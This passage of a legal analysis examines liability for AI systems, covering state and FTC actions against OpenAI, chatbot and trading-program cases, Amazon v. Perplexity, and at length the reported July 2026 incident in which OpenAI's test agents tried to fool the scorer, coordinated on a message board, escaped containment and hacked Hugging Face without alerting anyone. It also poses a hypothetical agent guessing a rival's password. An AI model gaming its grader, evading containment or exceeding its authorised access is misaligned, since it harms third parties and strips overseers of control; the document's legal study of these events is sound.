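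Liability depends heavily on how a company words its claims, because courts treat vague boasts as ordinary sales talk. The states object to claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", which a judge might find too vague. The age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app are more definite. The states also say OpenAI broke a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. The pledge was deceptive if OpenAI never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after abandoning it, but companies can also change their plans honestly. A developer can avoid most of this liability by promising less, without making its products any safer.

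OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Its statement, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes at length, lists parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. The company also says it wants to work with states on AI policies that apply to the whole industry. OpenAI, the defendant in one of the most prominent tests of existing law, therefore appears to prefer rules written for AI.

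The state lawsuits also cover agents. The complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about a July incident in which one of its agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Iowa has added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states call this kind of harm foreseeable. According to Fortune, OpenAI responded that it is reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident.

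The states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also ask the courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Such an order would apply before any harm occurred, and a state judge would in effect be regulating frontier AI under a general consumer statute. The request seems unlikely to succeed, because courts usually order a business that made a misleading claim to stop making it or correct it.

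The states may get much of what they want without a judgment. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. The company also promised stronger safety measures for children. Such a settlement can change a company's behaviour sooner than a series of appeals would, but it leaves the legal questions open, as the settlement in *Garcia* did.

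### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, but its spokesperson declined to say more, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that neither CBS nor ABC, which separately confirmed the inquiry with a senior official, described any specific conduct the FTC was examining.

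Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, first reported that the agency had sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the other details come from one unnamed person. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. This range of topics suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what happened, though an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

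The FTC could also bring a case for unfairness, which requires no misleading statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Because likely injury is enough, the rule could in principle apply to careless testing before anyone gets hurt. But the injury must fall on consumers. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, but it would be much harder to treat a large company that way if an AI agent broke into its servers.

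### Harm to a stranger before release

The claimants in these lawsuits benefit from a released product, an injured user and earlier complaints of the same kind. A hospital would have none of these advantages if a model still under test escaped and damaged its computers in a way that nobody had reported before.

The hospital's biggest problem under product liability is probably that the model has not been released. Because nobody has sold it, the hospital would probably have to rely on negligence and show that the developer tested the model carelessly.

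Since 1969 California has allowed bystanders to bring strict product liability claims, partly because they cannot inspect a product or refuse to use it, so being a stranger to the developer does not by itself bar the hospital's claim. But the consumer-expectation test makes little sense for a model that has no consumers. Deception law does not help the hospital much either. A state could sue the developer for misleading its customers about how it tests models, but it would have to show that the misleading statements were material. Parents choosing a homework tool would want to know how it responds to talk of suicide, but they may not care how well the developer contains unreleased models.

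The lack of earlier complaints also weakens the hospital's case. Garcia's lawsuit had been public for six months when Adam Raine died, so OpenAI can hardly say that nobody had raised the danger, even though the lawsuit concerned another company's chatbot. The hospital has no similar earlier lawsuit to cite, and no records from millions of users with which to estimate how often better containment would prevent an escape. California law partly helps the hospital, because its risk-utility test lets a jury judge a design with hindsight, but a claim for failure to warn covers only risks that were known or knowable when the company supplied the product.

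The hospital could not easily sue in advance, either. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster. Federal courts require a claimant to show an actual or imminent injury, and a hospital that has never heard of the model cannot show one.

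## Who is responsible for an agent acting for a customer

Once a developer has released an agent, the agent usually acts on a customer's instructions. Courts have long experience with tasks that one party assigns to another, and they can draw on it to decide who is responsible for the result when a machine does the work.

### A chatbot's promise and a program's price

The easiest cases involve a company whose own machine deals with the public. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

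In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay just over C$800, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies. Only the airline's care was at issue, so the tribunal did not have to attribute any knowledge to the chatbot. The decision does not bind other courts, but few judges seem likely to disagree with it.

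Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through a program. In April 2017, after an oversight at Quoine, the exchange's software stopped receiving outside prices. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set a fallback price of ten bitcoins per ether for times when there were too few other orders. Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine replied that the buyers had traded by mistake. A mistake of this kind undoes a contract only if the other side knew about it, but B2C2 had traded through a program, which cannot know anything.

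The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had chosen the fallback price as a precaution, without expecting to profit from anyone's mistake, so Quoine's defence failed. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and such a trader would have recognised an error at once.

The majority's method suited these programs because they were deterministic. The same inputs always led to the same output, so the programmer had in effect chosen the price in advance, whereas nobody chooses a frontier agent's actions this way.

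### Amazon v. Perplexity

In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, the website owner and the customer want different things. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, so the assistant had the user's permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

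In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a California federal court under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar state law. Amazon alleged that Perplexity covertly entered customers' accounts and disguised automated activity as human browsing, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). It sought damages and a court order to stop the conduct. In a statement quoted by CX Dive, Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in customers' "right to hire labor". The comparison was risky for Perplexity because people who hire labour often have to pay for the harm it does.

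In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that depends partly on who is likely to win. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). An appeal court suspended her order later that month. At the hearing in June, Stockopedia reports, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

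The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read that word as covering only people and organisations. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user had accessed the store, because the user's browser sent every request to Amazon and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users into criminals. They applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The state claim failed for much the same reason.

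The judges said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might reach a different result if an agent contacts a website from the developer's own servers. If so, liability would depend on an engineering choice that makes little difference to the website's owner. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a supplier helps its users, and to reach inconsistent results.

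Amazon asked a larger panel to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September, and the dispute went back to the trial court. There Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns contact between the two companies' servers, it challenges the fact that decided the appeal. No court has yet given a final judgment on any of Amazon's claims.

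IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's contractual conditions on agents are addressed to its users, not to companies like Perplexity. Amazon may therefore have its clearest contract claim against its own customers, whom it presumably does not want to sue.

### A flight booked through a rival's account

Amazon's customers wanted their agents to enter its store, but an agent may also enter a system that its user never wanted it to enter. Suppose a consultant tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent guesses the password to a rival consultancy's airline account and books the flight with the rival's discount and $600 of its travel credit. The rival then spends $5,000 having its systems checked.

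If the agent is a tool, people answer only for their own conduct in making or using it. A driver is liable for driving carelessly and a manufacturer for faulty brakes. The consultant was not careless in asking for a cheap flight, but probably still has to give back the $600, because courts can make even an innocent person return a gain obtained at someone else's expense. The developer may have been careless, but the $5,000 is a purely financial loss, which negligence and product liability seldom cover. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the consultant might even count as the person who accessed the account, though without the knowledge that hacking statutes require. The tool theory works much better when the customer directs each step, because a wrongful step is then the customer's own choice.

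### The agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that a worker commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. American courts ask, among other things, whether the worker was trying to serve the employer. A human assistant who broke into the rival's account to save the consultant money would meet that test, and a court could well make the consultant pay the full $5,600.

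Strictly, though, vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a liability that the worker already has. An AI agent has no liability of its own, so a court would have to extend the doctrine by analogy. It would also have to decide who counts as the employer. The consultant set the task, but the developer trained the agent, limits what it can do and may be able to switch it off.

Courts have faced a similar problem when one firm lends a worker to another, and they have often asked which firm controlled the work in question. Under that test, the developer is probably responsible. The developer can also prevent the next break-in for all its customers at once. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing by arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence that Perplexity controlled the assistant (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing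 in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026).

### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI programs as acting on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them. Because the programs have no intentions, a rule that depends on intention might excuse everyone involved. Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards instead. A court can presume that an actor intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can require reasonable care or impose strict liability regardless of intent. They argue that a company should not owe less care when it replaces a person with software.

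A reasonable person booking a flight does not guess a stranger's password, so the break-in falls below any plausible standard of conduct. The court's choice of objective standard could still decide who bears the $5,000 loss, because courts compensate financial loss more readily when the harm was intentional. If a court ascribes an intention to break in, the rival has a fair chance of recovering everything. If it asks only whether the developer took reasonable care, the limits on negligence claims for financial loss apply again.

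The approach is attractive in civil cases, and Mance's dissent in *Quoine* shows that judges can reason similarly. It is much less suitable for criminal law, where presuming an intention that nobody had could send someone to prison. It also does not settle how the consultant and the developer should divide liability.

### Reading the agent's log

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to divide responsibility by examining the interaction between the customer and the agent. A court would classify the harmful step, using the log of instructions, tool calls and approvals, and would ask four questions:

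- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation?

In the flight example, the consultant set a goal and the agent, without authorisation, broke in to achieve it. Yao compares such a customer to someone who hires an independent contractor, specifying the result and leaving the method to the contractor. The customer is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Instead, the developer, or the company that put the agent into service, is responsible for letting it take such a step without asking.

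The customer is not responsible if the agent abandons the booking and starts collecting passwords for some other purpose. Yao calls this autonomous drift and compares it to a "frolic", in which an employee leaves the job to do something personal. The developer is instead strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao discusses a real incident in which a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. A spending cap or an approval requirement would have prevented this, and a court can check whether an agent had either without understanding how the model works.

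The comparison with contractors explains why the customer is not liable better than it explains why the developer is. A human contractor who breaks into an account is personally liable, but an AI agent cannot be, so the rival still needs a claim against the developer in negligence or product liability, with the usual limits on such claims. The developer may also control the log. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against whoever was responsible for keeping them. Yao also concedes that users may get into the habit of approving every request.

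### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But if a machine learns new behaviour as it operates, neither can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame them, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

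In the flight example, the gap in responsibility arises when the agent decides to guess the password. The consultant did not know about it, and the developer did not foresee that particular step. The *Quoine* majority's method does not help either, because it relies on the programmer's state of mind, and no programmer made this decision.

Describing the danger more generally is one way to narrow the gap. Yao cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that alignment failures, in which a system does something its makers or users did not want, are foreseeable as a class even when a particular failure is not. Courts already judge foreseeability in much this way. Yao accepts that the argument helps establish a duty of care but doubts that it can divide fault between customer and developer. California has also barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself, though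 claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) goes further. It argues that tort cases should replace the search for a cause with strict liability or no-fault compensation, because human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate. In the flight example, however, a good log would show who set the goal and which step did the damage. The difficulty there is that no person did anything wrong. Strict liability solves that problem too, and the law has long used it for animals. The owner of a dog known to be dangerous must pay for its bites even if the owner was careful.

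Matthias wrote mainly about blame, but a court can award compensation without blaming anyone. Judges could award the rival full compensation by extending employers' liability to machines, a modest, general change that Dickinson would accept. The Ninth Circuit did not rule out this extension, since it decided only who had accessed Amazon's computers.

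## Hacking law and the Hugging Face break-in

In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit had to choose between a customer and a developer, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved no customer. OpenAI is the obvious defendant because it trained the agents, set their task and ran them on its own computers. The mental element is difficult to establish, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, or to have known at the time that they were doing so.

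### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another.

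Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 in the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

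Most of the attacking agents were trying to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and detect the cheating. The scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking into Hugging Face.

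The agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 July until the company shut them out on 13 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one small part of the system to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took passwords and some private data. This was a small-scale loss of control, since it lasted days and OpenAI could still stop the agents once it noticed.

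### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Its report gives this sequence:

- **May:** Agents in training began leaving notes for one another. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
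- **5 July:** After the agents' traffic had crashed an internal service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the hacking tests.

OpenAI learned of the break-in after it was over. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm went off over unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and OpenAI told the public a day later.

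Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

Nearly everything public about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI. METR's three investigators spent six days at the company and read over a thousand transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. But their agreed scope covered the behaviour of the agents under investigation, not the company's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. A lawsuit could uncover more, including internal messages.

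Other developers soon made similar disclosures. Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and later added a fourth incident. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for letting one of its models reach the internet and hack another company, and that Google disclosed a comparable case.

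### Two hacking statutes

The main offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. In 1986, Congress replaced the word "knowingly" in the 1984 version with "intentionally", partly to avoid punishing people who accidentally access someone else's files.

The nearest precedent for a program that did more than its maker wanted is the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to spread quietly, but it multiplied so fast that it crashed machines across the country. Morris had designed the worm to enter other people's computers, and an appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required intent only for the unauthorised access, not for the damage. OpenAI's case differs because, as far as anyone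 knows, the company designed its test to keep the agents out of other people's computers.

Recklessness matters for only one of the Act's offences of damaging a computer, and even there a prosecutor must first prove intentional access. Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, but they must prove the same violation a prosecutor would. The Act expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software, and a judge might treat a complaint about badly trained agents as one of those.

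California's hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code, is broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. In the Penal Code, "knowingly" means knowing the facts that make the conduct an offence, whether or not the person knows it is illegal. OpenAI could therefore have violated section 502 without wanting the break-in to happen, but only if it knew about the break-in in some sense.

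The table sets out what OpenAI's staff would have had to think when they restarted the tests on 7 July.

| State of mind | What staff would have had to think | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | They wanted the agents to enter outside computers | Yes, under both statutes |
| Knowledge | They were practically certain that the agents would do so | Yes under section 502, doubtful under the federal Act |
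| Wilful blindness | They thought it highly likely and deliberately avoided finding out | Courts usually treat it as knowledge |
| Recklessness | They saw a serious and unjustified risk and ran it anyway | Not for unauthorised access under either statute |
| Negligence | They did not see the risk but should have | No, though a tort claim might succeed |

### Would anyone prosecute?

Former prosecutors disagree about how easily the government could prosecute a company over its AI agents' break-ins. Michael Zweiback, who once ran the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If an agent caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it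 "a pretty big stretch" to call any of these break-ins intentional, and expected that even an agent's own intention would be hard to attribute to its developer.

Raj seems to be right about the federal hacking statute, because reckless testing doesn't amount to intentional access, though Zweiback may have other laws in mind. The law professor Ryan Calo also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), he says a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That standard is closer to what lawyers normally call knowledge, and it is hard to meet.

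The government has shown little interest in bringing such a case. Kash Patel, the FBI director, called autonomous attacks "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in September. He suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, and would not punish those who lawfully create something that a criminal then misuses. His answer does not cover the Hugging Face case, in which the developer acted lawfully, so far as anyone has shown, and no criminal misused anything.

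Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law", which leaves open whether anyone has. A White House executive order directs prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who use AI to break into computers. The order fits a criminal who uses a chatbot much better than a laboratory that fails to contain a model during a test. By late September the FBI had not announced any investigation of the developers.

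### The LASST lawsuit

Hugging Face has not sued either. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said at the end of July that it would not take legal action for the time being, and called on policymakers to consider the legal framework for this kind of risk. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an outside nonprofit based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

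LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing the agents to access them, by taking data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant", meaning hostile code. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the accusation as OpenAI failing to restrain hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control. No court has tested these allegations.

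Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue. LASST is neither, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that lets private claimants ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice if they have lost money or property because of it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's claim that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident.

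That may be enough for LASST to sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna after the association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding to one of Aetna's policies. The court required the association to have been defending its existing mission, and it did not count time spent preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI can answer that LASST ordinarily briefs people about AI incidents, so the break-in created no extra work. A judge could reasonably rule either way.

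LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, including through agents it develops or uses. It is not seeking damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes the injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops agents. But because the proposed order again uses the word "knowingly", OpenAI could tell the judge, if another group of agents escaped next year, that it had not known about that escape either. An order requiring particular precautions, such as an outside check of the test environment before each hacking test, would be easier to enforce.

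LASST must also show that the danger continues, because courts grant injunctions to prevent future wrongs. It cites other incidents that came to light after July, including one involving Australian government websites. OpenAI can point to changes it has made, such as removing the compromised service from its research environment and stopping all work with the research model.

OpenAI acknowledges that the break-in was "a serious incident" but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". In early October the case was still at its opening stage, and the court had not ruled on standing or on the hacking claim.

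### Using the agents' own reasoning

The most direct evidence of knowledge is in the transcripts, where agents often wrote that nobody had authorised what they were doing. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this kind of understanding and found strong evidence of it. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. METR also searched all the transcripts and found no agent that had tried to alert a human.

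LASST would have a much easier case if the agents had been human employees. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by eNCA, writes that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face. But even that comparison is open to challenge, because the agents were trying to fool OpenAI's scorer, not to serve OpenAI. If an employee hacked a stranger's computers to cheat on an office exam, the company could reasonably argue that the employee was acting on their own.

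The larger obstacle is that the law attributes people's knowledge to companies, and the Ninth Circuit recently described an AI assistant as a tool. Legislators can write a different rule. In civil claims, for example, section 502 attributes a child's hacking to the parent or guardian with custody. It has no such rule for machines, and a court may hesitate to create one under a statute that also carries prison sentences.

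Attributing an agent's reasoning to its developer would also produce odd results. Anthropic had told its models that they were working in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet. A court might therefore find that OpenAI knew what it was doing and Anthropic did not, even though neither company wanted a break-in. Anthropic also judged that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, so the court might have to decide whether a model can be wilfully blind. Developers would have a reason to train models not to write down their doubts, and investigators such as METR would lose some of their best evidence.

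### Relying on what staff had seen

LASST's argument is stronger when it concerns OpenAI's human employees. Under California's Civil Code, a company has notice of facts that its staff should have passed on, even if they didn't. Some federal courts go further and add together what different employees know. In 1987, an appeal court let a jury treat the Bank of New England as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have resisted this, particularly when an offence requires specific intent.

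With this help, LASST could establish that by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet, were passing messages to one another and had seized control of an internal service. The leaders' failure to see the significance of the messages would matter less, because the company would have notice of what the responders had found.

That still falls short of knowing that agents would enter another company's computers. Before restarting the tests, OpenAI had rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it had found. If staff believed those repairs would hold, they were not practically certain of another escape. Wilful blindness is no easier to prove. Under the US Supreme Court's usual test, defendants must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI's responders investigated, though perhaps not well enough. The case for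 wilful blindness would be much stronger if internal messages showed that someone had predicted a second escape and a manager had told them not to check.

LASST could also argue from the number of agents, since METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands after the restart. If each of *n* agents has an independent probability *p* of escaping, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To use invented figures, if *p* is 1 in 5,000 and *n* is 20,000, any particular agent is very unlikely to escape, but the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent. A company that knew both figures would be close to certain that at least one agent would escape.

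Courts are wary of this kind of reasoning. A skyscraper builder may be practically sure that somebody will die during construction, but nobody says the builder knowingly killed a worker. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of tort law judges often follow, would limit the reasoning to cases where the defendant is substantially certain of harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in a confined area.

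Hugging Face might qualify as a particular victim, because in May agents had already used exposed credentials for its website while looking for missing files. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether anyone noticed this at the time. Probably no one had estimated *p* for the repaired system, and the agents were not independent, because they shared what they found.

OpenAI discovered after the break-in that agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that its customers get. This suggests that an easy precaution was available. But because OpenAI learned this only afterwards, the finding is better evidence of carelessness in July than of knowledge, and so helps LASST less than it seems to.

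### Reading "causes to be accessed" broadly

Section 502 does not require OpenAI to have accessed anything itself, because it also covers anyone who "causes to be accessed" a computer. That phrase plainly covers a person who writes a program to break into a bank and lets it run overnight. LASST can argue that it also covers a company that knowingly launches agents trained for persistence, switches off their safeguards and gives them hacking tasks that they cannot solve as intended. On this reading, OpenAI must have known that it was running the agents, and running them must have caused the access, but OpenAI need not have known what they would do.

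Because "knowingly" comes before both verbs, the natural reading is that the defendant must know it is causing access to someone's computer and must know the facts that make the access unauthorised. The wording about causing access helps LASST with causation, but it doesn't change what OpenAI must have known.

The broad reading would also catch far too many people. A shop whose stock-checking program entered a supplier's private database because of a bug would have "knowingly" caused the access merely by running the program. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's interpretation of the federal statute partly out of concern for ordinary users, and a California judge would probably share that concern. A court could limit the broad reading to software that its owner has seen break out before, but liability would then depend mostly on the owner's earlier experience, and LASST would again have to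 show what OpenAI's staff knew.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. If it had discovered the intrusion on 12 July and let the agents continue, it would have known from then on that it was causing unauthorised access.

### The law against blaming the machine

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI did all three with the agents, so it can hardly deny that the section covers it, but it may dispute whether a few dozen hours of staff time count as harm that the agents caused to LASST.

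The section bars an argument OpenAI might otherwise have made, that the agents' choices broke the chain of causation between its own conduct and the break-in, as a criminal's independent decision sometimes does. But the section does not establish the knowledge that LASST has to prove for its hacking claim. When OpenAI says that none of its staff knew about the break-in, it denies part of LASST's case without needing to blame the agents.

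LASST can reply that this denial is the forbidden defence in different words. On this view, nobody at OpenAI knew because the agents acted on their own, and a developer should not escape liability by giving its systems so much independence that no human ever knows what they are doing. That concern is fair, but a court that accepted the reply would turn section 502 into something close to strict liability whenever an AI system was involved. The legislature gave no sign of wanting that. It expressly left defendants free to use other defences and to present evidence about causation and foreseeability. Letting a company dispute whether it could have foreseen a harm would make little sense if the law already presumed, without saying so, that the company knew about it.

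Whitmer describes the lawsuit as an effort to ensure that "existing laws are enforced". Section 1714.46 is now existing law, but California wrote it specifically for AI, so it isn't technology-neutral. LASST relies on it to settle whose act the break-in was, the question that section 502 handles worst. Section 1714.46 should be more useful in a negligence claim, which does not depend on what OpenAI actually knew.

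## Negligence, nuisance and strict liability in California's suit against OpenAI

LASST's hacking claim depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same break-in on 16 November 2026, and his claims depend much more on how carefully the company ran its tests.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions. Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

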